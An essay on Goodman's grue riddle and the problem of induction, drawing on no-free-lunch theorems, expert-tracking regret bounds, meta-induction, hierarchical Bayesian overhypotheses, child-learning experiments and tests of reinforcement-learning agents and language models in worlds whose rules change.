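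Someone who has watched a maple for several years should expect a leaf that is green in July to be red by late October. Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, points out that induction with a grue-like predicate works for leaves if we define it using green, red and the right date. Briggs thinks this exposes a confusion in the riddle. We expect leaves to change because we know what causes the change, and we expect emeralds to stay green because we know of nothing that would turn them blue.

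Knowing the cause helps, but people expected leaves to change colour long before anyone understood the pigments in them, because they had seen it happen in earlier years. Briggs's claim that whatever makes emeralds green will keep doing so is also a projection, and it has a grue-like rival.

A more useful difference is that October comes every year, so a learner can compare leaves before and after many past Octobers, whereas *t* comes only once. A signal is informative only if the learner has seen what happens both with it and without it. Suppose that the emeralds in the earlier example turn cloudy the day before they change. All 199 changes followed a cloudy day, and no cloudy emerald kept its colour. By Laplace's rule, the next cloudy emerald has a 200/201 chance of changing, and the next clear one has a 1/9803 chance. A learner who ignored the clouding and always predicted no change would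 be right 98 per cent of the time but would miss every change.

These cases support Moreland's argument in *On Projecting Grue* (2022) that nobody can declare "grue" unprojectible in advance, and that projectibility is a question of the ways in which a sample is random. Leaves picked in July are not a random sample of leaves throughout the year, so a learner should not project "green" from them to November.

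### A world without a rule

If the changes have neither a signal nor a stable rate, a learner may face any sequence of colours. In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved the **no-free-lunch theorems**, which show that no prediction method is better than another when averaged over all possibilities. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with oatmeal that may or may not be tasty on each of three days, and the same example works with the colours of three emeralds.

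A predictor guesses the colour of each emerald before seeing it, using only the colours seen so far. Two predictors, "Repeat" and "Switch", both start by guessing green. After that, Repeat always guesses the last colour it saw, and Switch always guesses the other colour.

| Sequence | Correct guesses by Repeat | Correct guesses by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| GGG | 3 | 1 |
| GGB | 2 | 2 |
| GBG | 1 | 3 |
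| GBB | 2 | 2 |
| BGG | 1 | 1 |
| BGB | 0 | 2 |
| BBG | 1 | 1 |
| BBB | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The totals must be equal, and the proof covers every possible predictor.

1. Fix any predictor and any pattern of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right.
2. The predictor's first guess is fixed. If we know whether it was right, we know the first emerald's colour.
3. That colour fixes the second guess, so knowing whether the second guess was right gives us the second colour. The third colour follows in the same way.
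4. Each of the eight patterns therefore comes from exactly one of the eight sequences.
5. Every predictor is right three times in one sequence, twice in three, once in three and never in one. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct guesses out of 24, or one half.

The same argument works for any number of emeralds. It also works in grue terms, because renaming the colours from some point on only rearranges the eight rows.

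### Whether the average matters

It isn't obvious that a learner in an ordered world should care about this average. Giving all sequences equal weight puts the learner at what Neth calls the Hume point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this weighting an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, and argue that Wolpert needs to justify it.

*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) answers a similar complaint from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Wolpert treats the average as a mathematical tool and says the theorems do not require believing that all sequences are equally probable. Anyone who replies that the real world is not uniform must still say how it departs from uniformity. Averaging over all possible priors, instead of all sequences, also leaves every method tied.

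Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, correctly objects that this second average only repeats the equal weighting at a higher level. If we average over every way of dividing probability among the eight sequences, each sequence again gets a probability of one eighth. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that the world is lawless. But Wolpert is right that "the world is ordered" does not select a method, any more than "nature is uniform" does.

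*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* dismisses the average on the grounds that our world is "massively structured". This is true of the world so far, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that past experience cannot be the original source of a learner's bias. A learner that gives equal weight to every possible series of prediction problems can infer nothing about the next problem from past ones, however many it has solved.

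Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to natural selection with a simple model. Each creature follows a fixed rule that gives one of 19 answers to each of 19 questions. One question comes up each day, and creatures that answer wrongly die. After three days, every survivor has answered all three questions correctly. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will answer a new question correctly on the fourth day. Selection improves prediction only if some rules were more common at the start. They think simple rules were more common when life began. The model strengthens the objection to Quine's use of evolution, because the starting population acts as a prior.

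Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the weaker conclusion that every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. This conclusion does not need equal weights. They recommend treating most learning methods as taking two inputs, the data and a model of the situation. Counting changes, for example, is a good method relative to the model in which *h* is stable. The learner must justify the model separately in each case.

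### Tracking the best predictor

A learner can have a guarantee that holds in every world if it aims only to do nearly as well as the best of some chosen predictors. Its **regret** is its total loss minus that of the best predictor.

Suppose the learner states a probability for each possible colour of the next emerald, and loses −log₂ *p* bits if it gave probability *p* to the colour that turns up. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, and 1 bit if it gave two colours even chances. It starts with equal weights on *M* predictors and updates the weights by Bayes's theorem. As with Solomonoff's prior, the bound depends on the starting weight of the best predictor, here 1/*M*, so the regret is at most log₂ *M* bits. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) state the same bound in natural logarithms and note that it does not depend on the number of steps.

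This guarantee is of little use if the best predictor changes. In a world with 500 green emeralds followed by 500 blue ones, "always green" and "always blue" are each wrong half the time. The learner can instead treat each way of switching between them as a separate predictor. With 1,000 emeralds there are 999 places to switch and two possible starting colours, so 2 × (999 choose *k*) predictors make exactly *k* switches. The one that switches from green to blue after the 500th emerald has zero loss, which limits the learner's loss as follows.

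| Switches in 1,000 emeralds | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 11 bits |
| 20 | 139 bits |
| 100 | 465 bits |
| 500 | 995 bits |

A learner who assigned even chances every time would lose 1,000 bits. The guarantee is therefore useful when changes are rare, but almost useless when they are as common as in a series of coin tosses.

There are too many combinations of switches to store a weight for each, but the methods in *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) need only one weight per predictor. In one, called fixed share, each predictor passes a small fraction of its weight to the others after every step. A predictor that has been wrong for a long time can then recover quickly when it starts to be right. The regret still grows with the number of switches. For a different measure of loss, *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) gives a regret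 bound proportional to √(*sT* log(*TN*)) for *s* switches, *T* steps and *N* options. If switches are rare enough, the regret per step approaches zero as *T* grows.

With "always green" and "always blue" as the predictors and a share of 2 per cent, the learner gives a 98 per cent chance to whatever colour it has just seen, the same forecast it would make if it knew that *h* was 0.02. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows that a learner can adjust the share as it goes, with no more extra loss than it would incur in estimating the unknown bias of a coin. The bounds on regret hold for every sequence, whether or not the rate of change is stable.

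Tracking also limits how much a learner can lose by using a strange vocabulary. If its predictors are "always grue" and "always bleen", the exchange of colours from *t* on adds or removes only one switch, at *t*. In a record of 1,000 green emeralds, the extra switch raises the limit on loss by about 10 bits. If the record already had 20 switches, one more would raise the limit by less than 6 bits. However, these limits apply to the total loss over the record, not to the loss on any particular emerald. Just before *t*, the learner that tracks grue with a 2 per cent share gives a 98 per cent chance that the next emerald will be blue.

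### Meta-induction

Schurz has used guarantees of this kind to answer Hume. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) describes **meta-induction**, which applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of all the available methods' predictions, with weights based on their track records. A method with total score *S* gets a weight proportional to e^(η*S*), where η = √(8 ln(*m*)/(*n* + 1)) for *m* methods and *n* rounds. Whatever happens, the meta-inductivist's average score falls short of the best method's by at most 1.77 × √(ln(*m*)/*n*). With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.085, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

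The justification has two steps. First, a mathematical proof shows, without assuming anything about the world, that meta-induction will do about as well as the best available method in the long run. Second, experience shows that ordinary induction has done better than alternatives such as guessing and clairvoyance, so the meta-inductivist should go on favouring it. If a real clairvoyant turned up, the meta-inductivist would start to follow their predictions.

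This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. Schurz points out that meta-induction outperforms inferior methods in uncountably many infinite sequences, but that equal weighting gives these sequences a total probability of zero. In the short run, he claims only that meta-induction does well in regular worlds and avoids large losses in irregular ones. Wolpert thinks the guarantees are weak when applied to real science, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every observation.

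Grue poses a more direct problem for the second step. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, considers "Goodman methods", which agree with ordinary induction up to now and differ at some later point. They have the same track record as ordinary induction, so a meta-inductivist must give them the same weight. If one method predicts green at *t* and one predicts blue, the forecast is an even chance of each. If one predicts green and nine predict blue, the forecast is a 90 per cent chance of blue. The forecast for *t* therefore depends on which methods are chosen.

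Bakshi reports that Schurz would exclude Goodman methods because they have a higher Kolmogorov complexity. Bakshi replies that this assumes the complex methods won't turn out to be right, which is the kind of inductive assumption the argument was supposed to avoid. The objection seems correct, but it leaves the mathematical guarantee intact, and the guarantee is useful after *t*. Suppose the meta-inductivist has seen 1,000 green emeralds, follows one green method and one grue method, and then sees only blue emeralds. After about thirty blue emeralds, the grue method has ten times the weight of the green method.

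Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods. This matters for Goodman methods because whenever one fails, somebody can propose another with a later switch date and a perfect record so far. Schurz says he has extended the results to growing pools, but the basic bound gets weaker as the number of methods, *m*, increases.

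Sterkenburg also objected that meta-induction can justify ordinary induction only for now, and only for the next prediction. Schurz accepts the first limit, since the justification of any scientific theory depends on present evidence. He answers the second by extending the method to predictions about the distant future, but concedes that predictive success alone cannot justify a law that is supposed to hold forever.

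### Whether a community could project "grue"

Bakshi's argument requires only a list of predictions that somebody could write down. People who use a Goodman method in everyday life are harder to imagine. Sydney Shoemaker argued in "On Projecting the Unprojectible" that we could never have good evidence that anyone was using one. His argument, as set out in MacCartney's *On the Use of Pseudo-Empirical Induction in Mathematics* (1990), compares Mr. A, who reasons as we do, with Mr. B, who projects "grue". Shoemaker considers three policies that Mr. B might follow.

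1. **He projects "grue" only now and then.** Mr. B still believes, as we do, that things that look exactly like green things are green. If he also expects later emeralds to look like earlier ones, he must expect them to be green, which contradicts his prediction that they will be grue.
2. **He projects "grue" wherever Mr. A projects "green", but otherwise reasons normally.** After *t*, he calls a stone "grue" on the same evidence that leads Mr. A to call it "green". The best explanation is that his word "grue" simply means green.
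3. **He replaces all his predicates with grue-like ones.** He may then apply "grue" to the right things after *t*, but from Mr. A's point of view his reasons are irrelevant. For example, he would conclude that stones with the marks of a ruby are rubies because earlier stones with the marks of an emerald were emeralds. Any agreement with the correct use of his words would be a coincidence, so it would not show that he means what he seems to mean.

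Shoemaker concluded that "nothing that could happen would be good evidence" that another person followed such a policy, and that we cannot make sense of adopting one ourselves.

MacCartney tests the argument on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. The rival conjecture makes an exception for some unchecked numbers. The first two steps of the argument still work, with some effort, but the third does not. We judge the colour or type of a stone by relying on generalisations about how such things look, which Mr. B has changed. But we can find out whether a number is the sum of two odd primes just by calculating, so a person with a different policy could apply the words correctly for good reasons.

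Shoemaker's conclusion also seems too strong for emeralds. Before *t*, Mr. B could say that he expects a spectrometer to read blue after *t*, and bet money on it. To be consistent, he would have to believe that something will change the light emeralds reflect, and revise his chemistry to match. The people of Chiron Beta Prime hold consistent beliefs of this kind about diamonds, because they also know about the suns. Shoemaker's argument does show that nobody can swap "green" for "grue" and leave the rest of their beliefs alone.

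## Learning from earlier cases which features to project

A learner who meets a new kind of thing has usually met many other kinds before, and can use them to judge which features are worth projecting. In Goodman's example, suppose we empty several bags of marbles from a stack and find that some held only black marbles and the others only white ones. We then draw one black marble from a new bag. We could normally infer little about the rest from a single marble, but here we expect them all to be black, because we now believe that each bag in the stack holds marbles of only one colour.

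This belief is an overhypothesis, a term Goodman defined using his notion of a parent predicate. If we replace both predicates in "All emeralds are green" with their parents, we get "All types of jewel are uniform in colour". Sapphires and rubies support this overhypothesis, so they indirectly support the claim about emeralds.

The same bags can support several overhypotheses. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, point out that we might conclude either that each bag is uniform in colour or that each bag is all black or all white. If we then draw a green marble from a new bag, we should expect more green marbles from that bag under the first overhypothesis, but the second gives us no guidance.

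### Determinations

In *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986), the computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to work out how a machine could reason like this. He imagined a traveller who meets her first Italian, a man called Giuseppe who speaks Italian. She concludes that all Italians speak Italian, but not that they are all called Giuseppe. Each generalisation has one supporting instance, but she treats them differently because she knows that people of one nationality usually share a language and that social groups use many names.

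Russell called the first of these regularities a **determination**. Nationality determines language if any two people of the same nationality speak the same language. Given this premise, we can deduce that all Italians speak Italian from the fact that one does. Russell required independent evidence for such a premise from other cases, such as French people who speak French.

Russell wrote a program to find useful forms of regularity. It worked backwards from a generalisation to the sets of facts that, together with the generalisation's instances, would imply it. Many of the results matched nothing in the real world, and the program could not identify them, so Russell chose the promising paths himself.

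One instance is often too few to generalize from. Jewel type does not determine colour, because diamonds come in several colours. But a weaker rule may hold: if *n* stones of one type share a colour, then all stones of that type do. Sapphires, rubies and amethysts support this rule, which Russell called an extended determination. Diamonds do not count against it, because *n* diamonds are unlikely to share a colour. Given this rule, a learner who has seen *n* green emeralds can conclude that all emeralds are green.

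Russell argued that the rule would fail if grue-like predicates counted as colours. Let "grue-1972" be grue with a switch date of 1972. Every emerald examined before 1972 was grue-1972, but the green ones examined since then are not, so the rule now has a counterexample.

This is a good reason to reject a list of colours that includes grue-1972. However, a grue speaker could include grue-2086 and leave out grue-1972, and no observation before 2086 would be a counterexample to that list. We could class the two predicates as the same kind, so that the failure of grue-1972 counts against grue-2086, but Goodman's reply to Carnap applies here too. For someone whose basic words are "grue-2086" and "bleen-2086", "green" is the predicate that switches at a date, so for them the failure of grue-1972 counts against "green".

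Russell wanted a theory that would work from any body of facts about any world, using only formal relations between sentences. Titelbaum's theorem implies that no such theory can favour green over grue unless it is also given a preference among predicates. Russell joked that a weevil living only on fixed-date treasury bonds would find "grue" perfectly natural. He suggested that our vocabulary contains information about the world, because people keep words that help them predict other things. For example, "green" helps us tell whether fruit is ripe. This may explain how predicates become entrenched, but "grue-2086" has so far been as good a guide to ripeness as "green".

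### A model that learns how uniform bags are

A determination allows no exceptions, so a single white marble in a bag of black ones refutes it. Kemp and colleagues replaced it with a **hierarchical Bayesian model**, which assigns probabilities at several levels at once. For black and white marbles, the levels are as follows.

- **The marbles:** the learner counts the colours it has drawn from each bag.
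- **Each bag:** a bag has an unknown proportion of black marbles.
- **The stack:** two numbers describe how these proportions vary. The first, β, is the average proportion of black marbles across the stack. The second, α, is low if each bag is nearly all one colour and high if most bags contain about the same mixture.
- **The top level:** the designer fixes a prior for α and β. Kemp and colleagues treated all values of β as equally likely and gave α an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which weakly favours uniform bags.

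If we know α and β, and have drawn *b* black marbles in *n* draws from a bag, the chance that the next marble is black is:

(*b* + αβ)/(*n* + α)

This is the Johnson–Carnap rule, with αβ as the starting weight for black and α as the sum of the starting weights. The assumptions behind that rule do not determine the weights, which the hierarchical model learns from other bags.

Suppose, for simplicity, that β is 1/2 and the learner considers only two values of α, 0.1 for nearly uniform bags and 10 for mixed ones. The learner gives both values equal prior probability and draws two marbles from each bag.

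1. If α is 0.1, the chance that the second marble matches the first is (1 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.95.
2. If α is 10, the chance is (1 + 5)/(1 + 10), or about 0.55.
3. Each matching pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of uniform bags by 1.75. A mixed pair divides them by 10.

| Bags seen, all with matching pairs | Odds for uniform bags | Chance that the second marble from a new bag matches the first |
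|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.75 to 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 269 to 1 | 0.95 |

Drawing one marble from each bag would leave the odds unchanged, however many bags the learner sampled, because a single marble can't show whether marbles from the same bag match. In Kemp and colleagues' simulations with 64 marbles from uniform bags, the model's probability for uniformity was highest when two marbles came from each of 32 bags.

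The model can also learn about the stack before it has much information about any one bag. In another simulation, 22 of 32 pairs were mixed, five were black and five were white. The model's estimates of α and β were then fairly precise, but its estimates of the proportions in each bag remained uncertain. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some knowledge may seem innate in children only because they learn the general pattern before the particulars.

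With several features, the model learns a separate α and β for each. Kemp and colleagues tested this on a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and others, in which adults imagined visiting an island and meeting one member of the Barratos tribe. That person was brown-skinned and obese. Participants inferred that most Barratos were brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues first gave the model data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. All members of a tribe had the same skin colour, while obesity rates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. After one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model's expected proportion of brown-skinned members was 0.99, but it needed many more examples to predict that most members were obese. A model with α and β fixed in advance gave 0.75 for both features, because it could not learn from the other tribes.

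### Teaching toddlers to use shape

By age two, children who hear a new name for an object usually extend it to things of the same shape, whatever their colour or texture. This preference is called the **shape bias**. *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) tested whether children could learn it from examples.

The first experiment involved 16 children aged 17 months. Eight of them came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of unfamiliar objects. The objects in each pair had the same shape and the same invented name, such as "zup", but differed in size, colour and texture. The other eight children had no training.

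In the tests, the experimenter named an object and asked for another one with the same name. The child could choose an object that matched the first in shape, colour or texture, so a child guessing at random would pick the shape match 33 per cent of the time.

| Shape matches chosen | Trained children | Untrained children |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the training | 88% | 36% |
| New names for new objects | 70% | 34% |

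The second row is the evidence for an overhypothesis, because a child could not learn directly from training on zups what shape goes with a new name. The training also seemed to help outside the laboratory. According to their parents' reports, the trained children learnt an average of 41 new object names in eight weeks, compared with 14 for the others. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learnt.

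Because parents of trained children might have started teaching more names at home, a second experiment gave three groups of eight children similar visits. One group repeated the original training and chose shape matches for new names 65 per cent of the time. Another group learnt two names that went with colours and two that went with textures, but showed no preference for shape, colour or texture with new names. The third group played with the same-shaped pairs without hearing names. They later chose by shape for the familiar objects, but not for new objects.

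Kemp and colleagues' model reproduces the main result when given feature counts for the training objects. The model does not explain the third group's result, because it learns equally well without names as long as its input specifies which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised that each pair formed a category.

Both experiments were small, and other factors also affect the shape bias. In *To Touch or Not to Touch*, a study of 336 children aged 17 to 30 months, Lorenz and Kucker include vocabulary size and the chance to explore objects among these factors. Some features may also be easier to teach than others. Kemp and colleagues cite a study in which Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of children to extend names by shape and another by material, and succeeded only with shape.

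Children also learn which features are useful for which kinds of category. They extend names for solid objects by shape, but names for substances by material. An extended version of the model can learn this distinction by sorting categories into groups, each with its own α and β. It infers the number of groups, with a prior that favours a small number. After two examples from each of two object categories and two substance categories, it chose a shape match for a new solid item and a material match for a new non-solid one.

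### What infants expect from a box

In *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, Dewar and Xu (2010) tested whether nine-month-old infants form overhypotheses. They measured looking time, because infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect.

In the first experiment, 48 infants watched a woman draw four objects from each of three boxes with her eyes closed. The four objects from each box had the same shape but differed in colour. She then drew an object of a new shape from a fourth box, followed by a second object whose shape either matched it or did not. Infants looked for an average of 14.3 seconds when the shapes differed and 11.3 seconds when they matched.

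The infants might simply have found two different shapes more interesting. To check this, the woman showed half of the infants a different sequence, in which she took the odd object from the first box, where its shape belonged, and placed it beside the object from the fourth box. These infants saw the same final display, but they looked at both outcomes for about equally long.

A second experiment, with 40 infants, swapped the roles of shape and colour. Infants looked for 11.4 seconds when the objects from the last box were of two colours and 8.7 seconds when they were of one. In a third experiment, 24 infants saw objects drawn only from the last box, and they did not look longer at mismatches. The contrast with the first experiment was clear for shape, but the contrast for colour was not statistically significant, so the evidence that infants generalised from the earlier boxes is weaker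 for colour.

The infants seem to have learnt within a few minutes which of two features was uniform. But they could already see both features, and every draw took place in one session, with no switch date to consider.

### Rules that change over time

There seem to be no experiments in which people learn "grue" itself and then predict what happens after the switch date. Villarreal, Vaday and Lee (2022) note in *Categorization in Environments that Change when People Learn* that most studies of human category learning use categories that stay the same or change independently of what people do. A few studies come closer to grue by using labels that apply to different things at different times.

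In *Learning Time-Varying Categories*, Navarro and Perfors (2009) showed 32 adults lines of different lengths on a screen. The categories contained the same lines in different orders. In one, the lengths rose and fell in a smooth wave. In another, they stayed near the middle of the range for a while, then jumped to one end, to the other end, and back for the last three lines.

*Anticipating changes* (Navarro and Perfors, 2012) reports that participants who had to say which of these two categories each line belonged to were right 76 per cent of the time. Three standard models of category learning that ignore order could not exceed 55 per cent on the same task under any settings.

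The other participants had to predict the next line in a category. After 50 lines in the wave pattern, they correctly predicted that the next ones would continue past the most recent lengths. After the jumps, their predictions were scattered. This is a sensible response to a pattern that had changed abruptly and might do so again. The participants were in a similar position to someone who knows that emeralds change colour but not when.

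The 2012 paper also reports an experiment on gradual change. On each of 100 trials, 59 adults saw a cartoon object above the ground and guessed whether it would flash red or blue. The colour depended on whether the object was above or below an invisible boundary, which rose steadily. Participants classified 76 per cent of the higher objects and 61 per cent of the lower ones correctly. The model that best matched their answers gave more weight to recent objects and shifted its predictions upwards, though by slightly less than the boundary rose.

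These participants readily projected a predicate much like "drift-hue", the colour scale that moves by one degree a year, because they had seen the boundary move. Neither experiment tests whether people would, like Goodman's grue speaker, expect a first change that nothing in their experience suggests.

### Whether the model answers Goodman

The hierarchical model explains why one marble can be enough and why a traveller generalises about languages but not names. It has more difficulty explaining why we project "green". Colour has proved uniform in many types of jewel, but a gruesome overhypothesis fits the same record.

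Suppose that, of the matching pairs the learner has seen from ten bags, five were green and five were blue, and all were drawn before *t*. If we record the marbles as grue or bleen, we get five grue pairs and five bleen pairs, so the odds in favour of uniform bags are still 269 to 1. Now suppose the first marble from an eleventh bag is drawn before *t* and is green, and the second will be drawn after *t*. A learner that counts colours gives a 0.95 chance that the second marble will be green, while one that counts grues gives the same chance that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

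Giving the model both features does not help, because it treats them as independent. It would assign a probability of 0.95 each to green and grue, although no marble first drawn after *t* can be both. The designer could add another level at which the learner considers whether bags are uniform in colour or in the grue-like counterpart of colour. But the draws before *t* are equally probable under both possibilities, so they do not change the odds the designer set between the two.

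Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must still supply the top-level prior and the way each level generates the one below. Their simulation of the shape bias also assumes that the learner can recognise a new shape as a shape and a new colour as a colour. They hope the top-level assumptions can be simple enough that nobody objects to them. *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) applies the same kind of model to science, where the higher levels correspond to what some philosophers call paradigms, and the model's highest level again needs a prior.

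Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that any learner, human or computer, must have a built-in space of hypotheses in the same sense as a Bayesian model. If so, needing a starting list is not a special defect of this model, and we should ask how much of the list a learner can acquire. Smith and colleagues mention simulations in which a learner that began without separate dimensions such as shape developed them by learning categories. Children might therefore learn some of the features on their list from experience. But this learning must also start from some sense of which things are alike, as Quine argued.

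The model can learn from a switch that has already happened. Suppose bags opened before some past date were uniform and bags opened since have been mixed. If the learner records the opening date as a feature, the extended model can sort the bags into two groups, as it sorts solids and substances, and stop generalising from one marble in the later group. To do this, it needs at least two marbles from each of several later bags.

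## Artificial agents in worlds whose rules change

The hierarchical model could handle a switch once it had seen marbles from both sides of it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have run similar tests on agents that act in simulated worlds. They let an agent learn, then change one of its world's regularities. The papers on NovGrid, ColorGrid, AutumnBench and the altered Atari games do not invoke Goodman, and their tests resemble his riddle only in structure. The agent's experience before the change fits both the familiar rule and a gruesome rule that already includes the change.

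### A different key for the same door

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn reward. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that changes the rules of a small grid world partway through training. In the main example, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. At first the yellow key opens the door, but from episode *t* on only the blue key does. "The key that opens the door is yellow before episode *t* and blue afterwards" has the form of a grue hypothesis, and it is true in this world.

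NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made changes. Some affect objects and others affect the agent's actions. A change can alter a property of a single thing, such as being locked, or a relation, such as which key fits which door. Balloch and colleagues also sort the changes by whether the best route to the goal gets longer (a barrier), gets shorter (a shortcut) or stays the same length (a delta).

| What changes | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
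|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | a door needs two keys instead of one | a different key opens the door | lava becomes harmless |
| Actions | the agent must repeat a command before it works | the agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | each forward move covers two squares |

The tool reports four measures.

- **Resilience** is how much better the trained agent does than a randomly acting one in the changed world, before any further learning.
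- **One-shot adaptive performance** is how well the agent does after a single episode there.
- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of steps it needs before its performance settles.
- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the level at which it settles.

Balloch and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm on a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door, and swapped the keys after 500,000 steps. The agent's resilience was 0.05, and its average reward was 0.22 after one episode. It needed about 300,000 more steps for its average reward to settle at around 0.8, whereas a person could work out the swap in a few tries.

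The agent's performance fell at the moment of the swap because it could not have known the swap was coming. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that the change comes at a time unknown to the agent, which learns of it only by experiencing it. After 500,000 steps in which the yellow key had always worked, going for it was the sensible choice, and the agent was in the position of someone who sees the first blue emerald.

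Some agents may never notice a change. If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key. Every episode will end as well as before, and the agent won't discover that it no longer needs the key.

### A goal that changes colour

The NovGrid agent meets a single change with no warning. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a world closer to the emeralds with a stable rate of change and a signal. Two agents, a leader and a follower, move around a 32-by-32 grid scattered with blocks of three colours. Both agents gain 1 point when either collects a block of the current goal colour, and both lose 1 point when either collects any other block. The goal colour has about a 2 per cent chance of changing at each step. The leader always knows the goal colour, but in the harder version the follower has to infer it from what the leader collects.

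A follower can learn a good deal from seeing the leader collect one block. If the block was red, the chance that red is still the goal ten steps later is about 82 per cent. Risukhin and colleagues hand-coded a simple follower that heads for the colour the leader collected last, and it did much better than every follower they trained by reinforcement learning.

What the trained followers learnt depended on the average value of a random block.

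| Reward for the goal colour | Penalty for another colour | Average value of a random block | What the follower learnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +2/3 | to collect every block |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | to collect the right colour often, with mistakes |
| 1 | 1 | −1/3 | to avoid all blocks |

The evidence suggests that the changing goal did not cause these failures. When Risukhin and colleagues varied the chance of a goal change from 0 to 75 per cent per step, the rewards hardly differed. Even a follower whose goal colour never changed did not learn to collect that colour. Agents could also fail when both knew the goal. Their joint reward ended slightly below zero when the full penalty applied from the start, but rose to 48.8 when the penalty was phased in. The agents seem to have learnt from the early penalties to avoid blocks before they could learn which ones were worth collecting. Most of the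 comparisons used only one training run, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### Games that become easier

A drop in score after a change could also mean that the new world is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation by making games easier. They altered the memory of old Atari games to produce more than 200 variations. One variation of *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars.

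Agents that had mastered the original games usually did much worse on the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on ten of 15 games, each tested with one variation. Delfosse and colleagues also recruited about 130 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in one where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new maze.

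*Pong* shows what may have gone wrong. The player and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth, and the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so the rules "move to the height of the ball" and "move to a height worked out from the opponent's paddle" produce nearly the same moves throughout training. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The agents' scores fell, which suggests that they had been using the opponent's position. They could not have learned from the original game that this was the wrong feature to project, because both features predicted the ball equally well.

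Some other agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changes in colour hardly affected them, but most still failed when the game's behaviour changed. The better set of predicates protected them only against changes in features those predicates left out.

The comparison with people is not quite equal, because the agents had finished training before they encountered the variations, while people could keep learning during 15 minutes of play. People also already knew that stationary cars are safe to walk past. The result is good evidence that the agents had learnt narrow rules, but it does not measure how quickly they could have learnt better ones.

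### AutumnBench

An agent may get as much reward from a narrow habit as from real understanding of its world, so its reward may not show what it has learnt. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to test this understanding directly in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark AutumnBench, released in October 2025, has 43 grid worlds, including board games, growing plants and sandcastles. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance.

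An agent first explores a world with no time limit and no reward. It can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. It then faces one of three tasks. Across all worlds and tasks, there are 129 problems.

- **Hidden frames:** the agent watches a recording from the same world with parts covered up, and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
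- **Change detection:** the agent acts in a version of the world where one rule changes at some point, and has to name the first frame that shows the change.
- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026.

| Model | Hidden frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
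|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The human score of 90.2 per cent is not an average. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score because they judged that many participants made little effort. Each model had one attempt. The gap between the models and a typical participant is therefore smaller, but some of the models' scores are still low. Guessing among six options gives about 17 per cent on hidden frames. An agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal in about 40 per cent of the planning problems, more than any of the first five models did.

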